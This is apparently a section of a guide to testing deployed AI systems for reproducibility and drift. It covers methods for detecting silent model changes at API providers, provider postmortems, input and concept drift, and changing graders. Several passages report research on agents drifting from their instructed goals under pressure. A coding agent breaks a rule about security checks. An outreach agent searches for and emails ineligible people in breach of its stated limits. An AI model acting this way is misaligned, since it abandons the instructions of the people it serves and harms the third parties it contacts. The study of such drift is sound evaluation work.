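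The method is expensive for what it detects. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An airline with one model could afford that, but it would still have trouble detecting small changes. For two independent samples of 200 requests and an accuracy near 90%, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 6 points could easily be noise. Repeating the same 200 requests narrows this margin, but marking each reply right or wrong discards most of the information in it, so a model could reword every reply without changing its score.

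### Comparing the text of many replies

*Model Equality Testing* tests for a change by comparing replies with each other, so the tester doesn't need an answer key. In the version that Chauvin's group later used as a comparison, the tester samples 50-token replies to 25 prompts at a temperature of 1. The test counts the positions at which two replies differ, then checks whether replies from the same period resemble each other more than replies from different periods do.

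Leshin's group built a monitoring service, Stability Monitor, on a related measure called energy distance. If X and X′ are two replies from the old sample, and Y and Y′ are two from the new one, then

energy distance = 2 × (average distance from X to Y) − (average distance from X to X′) − (average distance from Y to Y′)

In the simplest case, the distance between two replies is 0 if they make the same decision and 1 if they don't. If the assistant grants a refund 80% of the time in May and 30% of the time in June, a May reply and a June reply disagree with probability 0.62. Two May replies disagree with probability 0.32, and two June replies with probability 0.42. The energy distance is twice the first probability minus the other two, or 1.24 − 0.32 − 0.42 = 0.5. If the rate had stayed at 80%, the energy distance would be 0.64 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. Stability Monitor does the same with whole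 replies, after converting each into a list of numbers.

One set of samples takes 800 requests, each only a few tokens long, and the service usually repeats it every few hours. To control false alarms, it accumulates evidence as *e-values*. When nothing has changed, an e-value averages at most 1, like the money held by a gambler who starts with €1 and bets at fair odds. He has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching €20, however many bets he makes. A monitor that waits for an e-value of 20 can therefore limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% for the whole monitoring period, instead of 5% for each test.

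The researchers tested the service on five kinds of deliberate change, including a new model family, a newer version and rounded weights. It detected four at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect the fifth, a small change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

They also monitored several companies that host the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. The alarms probably don't mean that DeepInfra installed a new model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that a provider may spread requests over dissimilar machines, which makes a change hard to distinguish from constant instability.

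The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer requests because its questions are simpler. It asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern varies from model to model. With five such questions and a total of 250 requests, the test usually detected that a reseller had substituted one of 16 models for another, at a cost of between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit. The tester needs access to a trusted endpoint for the genuine model at least once, to record its pattern of choices.

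### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

A sampled token reveals little about the probabilities behind it. If a model outputs "refund" once, the probability of that token could have been 51% or 99%. Some providers also return the *log probabilities* of the most likely tokens, which are the natural logarithms of their probabilities (a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.69). Chauvin's 2025 study uses these to detect model changes with very short requests.

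The method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The numbers fluctuate from request to request because of server load and differences between machines, so the tester repeats the request and averages. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first sample, b̄ᵢ its average in the second, and n the number of tokens that appear in either, then

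S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first sample and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models by fine-tuning them, pruning them or adding random noise to their weights. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a method ranks an altered copy as more changed than an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 50%. The cost is for running the prompts once an hour for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

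| Method | Access needed | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Text and an answer key | 88% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 67% | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 92% | $0.14 |

The difference between 88% and 92% is within the margin of error, so log-probability tracking's clearest overall advantage over the algebra questions is its lower price. It was also much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected pruning that removed a thousandth of the weights, whereas the algebra questions did so only when about a sixteenth were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. It could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. In one model, the first LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000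 times less than an ordinary step did.

The main limitation is access. Of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also withdraw access. In September 2025, the researchers found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although not on its own service.

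### Four months of hourly checks

Each request costs so little that Chauvin's group could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Each hour, they calculated S for the latest 24 responses against the 24 before them, in effect comparing one day with the previous day. After a sudden change, S rises for a day, peaks when the change lies between the two sets of responses, and then falls.

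Nobody outside the providers knew when real changes had occurred, so the researchers couldn't check whether their alarms were correct. They chose a strict rule with two conditions. S had to exceed 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. It also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, calculated over 100 samples, or about four days. The first condition excludes small shifts, and the second prevents repeated alarms at endpoints that always fluctuate.

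The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven providers. The group tracked endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the average was about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared at both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been slightly fewer separate events.

The rate of suspected changes varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 9 in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had none in 6.9. Of the 37 affected models, 34 had public weights, which customers might expect to make them more stable. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't account for the whole difference. The seven companies that host open models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. A model's published weights are fixed, but each host chooses its own number format,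 software and machines.

These changes remain unconfirmed. When the group asked four providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The false-alarm rate is also unknown. A jump of 12 standard deviations would practically never happen by chance if S followed a bell curve, but nobody has shown that it does.

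The strict rule probably also missed real changes. A fault that lasts three hours affects only an eighth of a 24-hour window. If a provider moves 5% of its traffic to a new version each day for 20 days, each comparison between neighbouring days captures only a twentieth of the total change. An airline could catch slow changes like this by also comparing each day with the day it approved the model.

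### Prompts on which the model is nearly tied

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published B3IT, a cheap method that needs only the model's text output. It relies on the nearly tied inputs described earlier. The tester finds these by sending many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later compares three new answers to each prompt with that baseline. Even a slight change to the model usually makes it return the same one of the tied tokens every time.

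One prompt would be far too weak a test, because if two tokens are exactly tied and nothing has changed, three answers in a row will match with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. If the five prompts are independent, the chance that this happens on all of them is about 1 in 1,000.

B3IT had a detection score of 90% on altered copies of nine open models and cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, which the researchers this time also ran at a temperature of zero, scored 61% for about the same cost and 88% for $67 a year, much better than the 67% it scored for $146 in the earlier comparison. The two comparisons used different sets of models, but the earlier one may have understated how well Model Equality Testing can perform.

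The group searched 131 commercial endpoints and found usable prompts at up to 78% of them. The method failed where the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. In an earlier trial, the group checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. It counted a change only if the answers stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition, including one where Together AI had replaced a Mistral model. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The comparison doesn't show that changes have become more common, because the trial covered mainly cheap endpoints and used a different rule for counting changes.

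### Faults that affect only some requests

All these methods work best when a change affects every request. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. The company eventually found three faults in the systems that run the models, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first fault, introduced on 5 August, sent some short requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault worse, and at its peak two days later it affected 16%. The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English reply might contain Thai characters. The third was an error in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions.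 It sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

A fault that affects a share m of requests produces a mixture. If R is the distribution of replies from the faulty servers, then

Q = (1 − m)P + mR

With m at 0.8%, a monitor that sends one request an hour has an 82% chance (0.992²⁴) of missing the faulty servers for a whole day. Even if m had stayed at 16% all day, the average log probabilities would have moved by only 16% of the difference between the two kinds of server. The alarm, set at S = 1.0, would have gone off only if that difference exceeded 6, a factor of about 500 in probability. Chauvin's 2025 study didn't cover Anthropic's endpoints, but its rule would probably have missed this fault.

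The problem affected users more than these percentages suggest. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the degradation users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

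Anthropic made a second disclosure about Claude Code in April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users saw very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes these symptoms to three causes.

| Introduced | Change | Reversed or fixed |
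|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A lower default for how long the model reasons | 7 April |
| 26 March | A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 10 April |
| 16 April | An instruction in the system prompt to write much shorter messages | 20 April |

The weights and the service that Anthropic sells to developers stayed the same throughout. An outsider who sent "x" to that service every hour would have found nothing wrong, even though programmers using Claude Code were getting worse results. The airline should therefore run its checks on both the finished refund assistant and the model underneath it.

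Anthropic ran evaluations for several weeks before adding the instruction and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran a broader set, and performance fell by 3% on one test. Outsiders can't check whether the company's two disclosures are complete, but they are unusually detailed and don't make Anthropic's testing look good. Status notices usually give much less detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, initially listed three affected parts of its service but didn't make clear whether answers had become worse or only slower.

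### Changed behaviour and lost ability

An alarm shows that the distribution of replies has changed, but the change may not matter. In the 2025 study, the text of the tokens changed at one endpoint run by the host Chutes, while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin's group thinks the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. Miao and colleagues found that different settings could make their test reject an endpoint that was serving the right model.

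People can also mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* According to Leshin and colleagues' summary, accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour shifted measurably over several months. GPT-4's results on one test, which asked whether numbers were prime, seemed to show that it had become worse at mathematics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that the test showed changed behaviour, not lost ability.

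The refund assistant's test score can change even if its ability to tell who is owed a refund does not. Suppose all 200 requests in a test come from passengers who are owed a refund. An old version that refunds everyone scores 100%, and a new version that gives everyone a voucher scores 0%, though neither can tell who is owed what. Adding 200 requests from passengers who are owed vouchers would expose the problem, because both versions would then score 50%. A prime-number test has the same weakness if most of its numbers are prime.

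Kapoor and Narayanan's point matters most to someone who wants to know what a model is capable of. A change in behaviour alone can still harm customers, since the 200 passengers would all have lost their refunds. Even a change of format can cause harm if the airline's payment system can't read the new replies.

A cheap monitor is therefore most useful as a trigger for a more expensive test. When the monitor raises an alarm, the airline can rerun its benchmark and compare each request's result with the stored one, as it would after rounding the weights.

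The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing an equality test doesn't prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the samples in it. A dishonest reseller could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The airline can make its checks harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary traffic and using real passengers' requests, with the names removed, instead of a conspicuous "x".

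### What a version pin fixes

Many providers offer *version pins*, names that refer to one release of a model, often by its date. A customer who uses a general name such as "gpt-4o" may get a new release whenever the provider chooses. A pin is meant to prevent that. It would have protected a customer from the kind of change that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured, because they compared releases that were openly labelled as different.

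Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that a provider can change batching, quantisation, safety layers and routing without changing the version of a pinned model. The records in the 2025 study suggest that a model's stability depends more on the provider than on the date in the model's name. Between June and December 2025, the researchers detected no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but they detected three at Fireworks's endpoint for DeepSeek's V3-0324, whose name also identifies a particular release.

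Pins can also expire. The Mistral model that Together AI replaced had a version number in its name, but requests for it still went to another model. An airline would be safer if the old name stopped working, because its engineers would notice at once and could test the replacement before any passenger used it.

A company can get a firmer guarantee by running an open model itself. It can keep its own copy of the weights and use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that the file hasn't changed. It would also have to keep the software, settings and type of hardware the same, and it would lose the provider's repairs and improvements. A company that rents its model can ask for a contract that requires notice before the provider changes the weights, number format, system prompt or safety filters. Without that requirement, it may learn no more than Chauvin's group did from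 Lambda and Nebius.

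## Does a system get worse as its surroundings change or its task grows longer?

The airline's refund assistant can get worse even if the airline runs its own copy of an open model and never changes the weights. The requests, fare rules and booking system all change, and as a conversation grows longer, the model has to process more earlier text before each answer.

### Four kinds of change

Let x stand for a kind of request, P(x) for its share of all requests, and c(x) for the chance that the assistant handles it correctly. Then

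accuracy = Σₓ P(x) c(x)

A change in the mix of requests alters P(x), while changes in the rules, the tools or the context alter c(x).

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs (input drift) | Group bookings rise from 5% to 20% of requests |
| The correct answer to the same input (concept drift) | The airline shortens its refund window from 24 hours to 12 |
| The tools or data sources | The booking database switches from local time to UTC |
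| The context and memory within a task | By the fortieth message, the model is also reading the 39 before it |

An unannounced change by the provider can look like any of these, so the airline should rule that out first. It should then update the instructions if there is a new rule, repair the database if it is faulty, and perhaps start a new conversation if the current one has grown too long. In the Princeton study, agents mostly coped with renamed fields and new date formats. A time that is an hour off is harder to handle because it looks normal.

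### Measuring a change in the inputs

The Population Stability Index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares how cases are spread over a set of categories at two times. If eᵢ is the earlier share of category i and aᵢ the current share, then

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose half of the airline's cancellations in May come within 24 hours of booking and half come later, and in June the split is 60/40. Then

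PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) ≈ 0.018 + 0.022 ≈ 0.04

Under a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means stability and one above 0.25 means a large shift, regardless of sample size. But with k categories and samples of n and m requests, the PSI averages about (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m) even when nothing has changed. For two categories and 50 requests a month, that average is 0.04, the same PSI as a shift from 50/50 to 60/40. For 20 categories and 200 requests a month, it is 0.19, a moderate shift under the rule.

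The index depends on P(x) but not on c(x), so it can rise without any loss of accuracy. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of early cancellations and 85% of late ones. If the share of early cancellations rises from 50% to 80%, the PSI is 0.42, well into the alarming range, but accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time on every kind of request, and a fifth of cancellations come between 12 and 24 hours after booking. The airline then shortens its window to 12 hours without updating the assistant. Passengers write exactly as before, so the PSI is zero. But most of the assistant's answers to that fifth of requests are now wrong, and its overall accuracy falls to 74%.

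The result also depends on the categories. An index of cancellation times won't register that half the passengers have started writing in Portuguese.

### A hospital model before and after

Hospitals have used predictive models long enough to compare their performance over time. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Otles, Oh and colleagues compared a model's results on records from 2019–20 with its results in live use on 26,864 hospital stays from July 2020 to June 2021. The model predicts which patients will catch an infection in hospital.

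| Measure | 2019–20 records (95% interval) | 2020–21 live use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.778 (0.744 to 0.815) | 0.767 (0.737 to 0.801) |
| Error in the stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.163 (0.161 to 0.165) | 0.189 (0.186 to 0.191) |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who caught an infection than to one who didn't. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an infection and 0 for none. The model ranked patients almost as well as before, and the small drop in AUROC could be noise, but its probabilities clearly got worse. A hospital that gives extra attention to its ten highest-risk patients might not notice a difference, but one that acts whenever the stated risk passes a fixed threshold could be treating too many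 or too few people.

The researchers attributed most of the gap to differences in how the hospital extracted and prepared the data, even though the live period fell in the pandemic, when patients and treatment were changing. The older results came from a research database and the newer ones from the live record system. This is only one model, but it shows why a team should check its data connections before retraining.

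On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the agency suggested that systematic monitoring is becoming more relevant for these devices. In Compliance's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the FDA's questions by group, covering metrics, evaluation methods, data sources, what should trigger a response, and how people interact with the device.

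The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* was for discussion only, not draft or final guidance, so it gave manufacturers no new monitoring duties. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and as of early October 2026 the FDA did not appear to have issued guidance based on the replies.

### When correct answers arrive late or never

Measuring a system's accuracy in use requires knowing the right answers. A hospital learns only days later whether a patient caught an infection, and its own actions make the record harder to interpret. If a nurse isolates a high-risk patient who then never gets infected, a correct warning from the system looks like a false alarm.

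The airline has a different problem, because it hears mainly from passengers who lost money. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 requests a month, underpays 50 passengers and overpays 50. If 60% of the underpaid passengers complain, the airline gets 30 complaints. If the airline then shortens its refund window and the assistant overpays 150 passengers instead of 50, total errors double but the airline still gets 30 complaints.

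An error can stay hidden until it reaches a court. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. No part of the system compared the chatbot's claims with the policy. The first effective check was a tribunal, which found the airline liable. The account does not show that the chatbot had ever answered correctly, so the case is an example of an undetected error rather than drift.

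Bajaj classes 53% of 36 publicly documented failures as silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The percentage is rough because the collection is small and can't include failures that nobody has discovered.

The airline can monitor the assistant's outputs while it waits for correct answers. If the share of refunds jumps from 50% to 60%, the airline should find out why, though accuracy may not have fallen. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

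A more dependable method is for clerks to work out the right answer for a random sample of requests, whether or not anyone has complained. An airline that checks 100 requests a month and knows its system is usually about 90% accurate would probably notice a fall to 80% within a month, but it could easily miss a fall to 87%.

### Goal drift in a simulated trading firm

An agent's own work also changes its surroundings. Every message it reads, tool result it receives and action it takes goes into the context for its next step. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original instructions as this context grows.

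In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for drift by having four models manage a fictional firm's share portfolio. The standing instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The available shares fell into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase showed which goal the model was serving. Each step represented a quarter of a year.

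In one experiment, the agent spent 30 steps under pressure from news of more successful competitors, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions. Once it had strayed, it also read articles praising the new direction. No message directly told it to change its goal. The researchers compared each run with one that had no pressure:

drift score = share of budget spent on the right shares without pressure − share spent on them under pressure

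A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. If the agent does better under pressure, the score is 0. Scoring gains as 0 makes the average slightly too high for an agent whose results vary at random, because chance drops still raise it.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Most of the drift disappeared when the instructions also called this the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other goal.

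Blunter instructions did not prevent drift in a harder version of the task. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily to serve its real goal of cutting emissions, then notice when it had reached a set target and switch back. The temporary phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the 10 steps after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it was a little slow to sell the old ones in the hardest conditions. The other models were also worse at selling than at buying.

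A long context alone doesn't seem to explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of random replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

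### Newer models under pressure

These four models are now old. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with more recent ones, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, which now have successors too. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did. All the models had very explicit instructions, which had also worked well on the older ones, so the result shows less about how well newer models follow a loosely written goal.

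The newer models were less robust when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it fully.

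These continuations all started from a single GPT-4o mini run, so another record might give a different ranking. Some of the failures may also reflect unclear instructions. In other runs, models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, and GPT-5 mini succeeded consistently only when its instructions stated that the budget included shares it already held. In a simpler simulation, where agents decided the order of emergency patients in a queue, most models recovered from the mistakes they inherited.

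Still, the finding matters if the airline saves money in a common way, by using a cheap model for routine messages and passing difficult conversations to a stronger one. The stronger model's input will then include the cheap model's mistakes, so the airline should test the stronger model on such conversations as well as on fresh ones.

Coding agents showed a more gradual change. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in random order, with a rule that applied to every task. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to favour speed and skip a repeated security check, while the code comments included arguments for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which required the check. Because the order was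 random, harder tasks at the end can't explain the rise in violations. But the comments accumulated along with the tasks, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer work from the effect of more persuasion.

Ordinary requests from a manager can have a similar effect. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) had an agent email clients of a fictional Hong Kong investment firm while a manager kept asking it to reach more people. In one version, the instructions required recipients to be existing clients, qualify as professional investors and have consented to marketing. After six requests, the agent had searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs but emailed any in only 2 or 4 of them (the paper gives both figures). An evaluation that counted only the emails would have missed the searches, which were an early warning.

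When the instructions mentioned none of these conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. In the worst case, it emailed 220 people, of whom 14 were eligible. These results strongly support writing the conditions down. They are weak evidence of drift, because the experiment did not test vague instructions without pressure, and the agent might have emailed the wrong people from the start.

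Voroshilov also separates drift from other causes of the same breach. Even without pressure, each run included between one and five recipients whose eligibility the firm couldn't prove. The agent had searched correctly, but duplicate records contradicted each other.

### The Agent Stability Index

Several of these experiments needed a specially built world in which every wrong step is easy to count. An index that worked on ordinary logs would be more practical. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes one for systems in which several agents work together, the Agent Stability Index (ASI). It combines 12 measures in four groups of three, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability:

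ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

C is the average for response consistency, T for tool use, I for coordination between agents, and B for what Rath calls behavioural boundaries: the length of replies, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Each window covers 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

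Rath tested the index only in simulation, modelling 847 workflows. The reported success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they don't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

The formula also lets good scores in three groups of measures hide a complete failure in the fourth. Suppose people have to override every decision, new kinds of error appear constantly and the length of replies varies wildly, so that B falls to 0 while the other three groups stay perfect. The index is then 0.80, and no alarm goes off. A system that was consistently wrong from the start would also score close to 1. An airline might still find the separate measures useful, particularly the rate of human intervention, but it would do better to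 set an alarm on each one.

### Harmful drift and useful adaptation

A stability index counts every change in behaviour as a loss, but people give agents memory so that their behaviour will change. For example, an assistant that has learned a passenger's preferred language should answer differently from one that hasn't.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to isolate the effect of accumulated context. They collected 57 long sessions from real users of coding agents. At several points in each session, they copied the context, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as which programming language the model liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the session was unaffected. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner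 of an assistant, and the drift was the difference between the two scores.

This drift affects persona rather than goals, and an answer of "Python" instead of "I don't have preferences" harms nobody. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then declined slightly, so it did not build up with length. It hardly changed when the software summarised earlier messages to save space. An extension in September 2026 found wide differences between the newest models, with a drift of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

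The same accumulated context could help or hurt. In one long session, it led several models to add explanations when the instructions asked for only a command, although newer models mostly followed such instructions. When an agent continued the same task, the context made its next tool call more accurate. Ding and colleagues attribute this improvement to useful details such as file names and error messages, because it almost disappeared when the task changed. Wiping the context would remove both the harm and the benefit.

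The airline can use the same method to judge its assistant's memory. For each request, it would first decide whether the memory should matter, then run the request on two copies of the system, one with an empty memory and one with the accumulated memory.

| | Result differs with memory | Result stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Memory should matter ("reply in my usual language") | Useful adaptation, if the new result is right | The memory isn't working |
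| Memory should not matter (a cancellation after 20 hours) | Harmful drift, if the new result is wrong | As intended |

The airline has to decide this beforehand, because afterwards a developer could describe almost any change as adaptation. People can also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, when GPT-5 mini restored a security check that its instructions had told it to skip, its operator would have seen this as breaking a rule, but a security engineer might have welcomed it.

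### When the grader or the answer key changes

A score can also fall because the grading has changed. Many testers use a language model to grade the replies, and that model can change too. Human graders may become stricter or more lenient over time.

Stored replies make it possible to separate the two effects. Let S(replies, grader) be the score that a grader gives to a set of replies. Then

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(new, new) − S(old, new)] + [S(old, new) − S(old, old)]

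The first bracket is the change in the assistant, as judged by the new grader, and the second is the change in the grader. Suppose May's replies scored 90% in May and June's replies scored 84% in June, a drop of six points. The airline re-marks May's replies with the June grader, and they score 85%. One point of the drop therefore comes from the assistant and five come from the grader.

The choice of grader can determine whether drift appears, even without any change over time. When Ding and colleagues had models from five families score the same replies, the average drift was positive according to some graders and negative according to others. Saebo and colleagues checked code with both a program that searched for fixed patterns and a language model. In one experiment that put no pressure on the agents, the program counted more and more violations over time, but the language model, which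 looked only for deliberate violations, did not confirm them. The agents may have been making mistakes rather than breaking the rules on purpose.

An answer key can go out of date even when no grader is involved. Suppose an airline's assistant follows its instructions perfectly, and a fifth of the test requests concern cancellations between 12 and 24 hours after booking. If the airline shortens its refund window to 12 hours, the key's answers to those requests will be out of date.

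| Assistant's instructions | Answer key | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | Old rule | 100% | 80% |
| New rule | Old rule | 80% | 100% |
| Old rule | New rule | 80% | 80% |
| New rule | New rule | 100% | 100% |

If the airline updates only the assistant, the test score drops even though the assistant performs as well as before. If it updates neither the assistant nor the answer key, the score stays perfect while one passenger in five gets the wrong result. The airline can avoid both mistakes by recording which version of the fare rules each answer in the key depends on and reviewing those answers whenever the rules change.

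## How could the three measures be combined in one test, and what would passing it show?

The airline could separate the effects of sensitivity, reproducibility and drift by testing all three on the same set of requests, varying one thing at a time in a fixed order. Three separate tests would be hard to interpret. An answer that changes after a paraphrase might also have changed if the same request had been repeated, and a lower score in June might come from new wordings or a few unlucky runs rather than from drift.

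### Repeat, vary, return

| Stage | What stays the same | What varies | What the airline learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat | Requests, wording and configuration | Nothing on purpose | The noise floor |
| 2. Vary | Requests and their correct answers | Wording, then configuration | Sensitivity, beyond the noise floor |
| 3. Return | The whole set from stages 1 and 2 | The date | Drift, beyond the noise floor |

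Before stage 1, the airline should write down which results it will accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the assistant scored. It should also test the finished assistant, not just the model underneath. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to reach a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. The test copy must be isolated from live services, or test requests will trigger real payments.

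The noise floor has several layers, and the airline can measure each with a different kind of repeat:

- It can grade the same stored replies twice. Any disagreement comes from the grader.
- It can replay requests from the same state, if the system allows this. The replies should match exactly.
- It can send the requests again as passengers would, with new random seeds and ordinary server load.
- It can do this on several days, because runs from one afternoon share that afternoon's conditions.

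If the grader changes its verdict on 1% of replies and two ordinary runs disagree on 8% of requests, most of the noise comes from the assistant. A better grader would hardly reduce it.

The airline measures the noise floor first because it has to subtract that floor from every later flip rate and use it to work out how many runs the later stages need. If two unchanged runs disagree on a quarter of the requests, the airline should find out why before it pays for paraphrases.

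Stage 2 has to come before stage 3 because the airline needs a fixed set of wordings to reuse. If it used new paraphrases in June, their effect would look like drift. Drift can also look like sensitivity to wording, for example if the airline tests the original wordings on Monday and the paraphrases on Thursday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday. The airline can avoid this by finishing the first two stages within a few days and sending original and reworded requests in random order.

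In stage 2, the airline should include paired requests whose correct answers differ, so that an assistant can't pass by ignoring the facts. It should also test the configurations it might use, such as a model with rounded weights or a second provider. With 200 requests, 5 wordings, 4 configurations and 5 runs, testing every combination would take 20,000 attempts. It would take fewer to vary the wording in one configuration, vary the configuration with one wording, and then check a few combinations, in case a rounded model fails only on informal messages.

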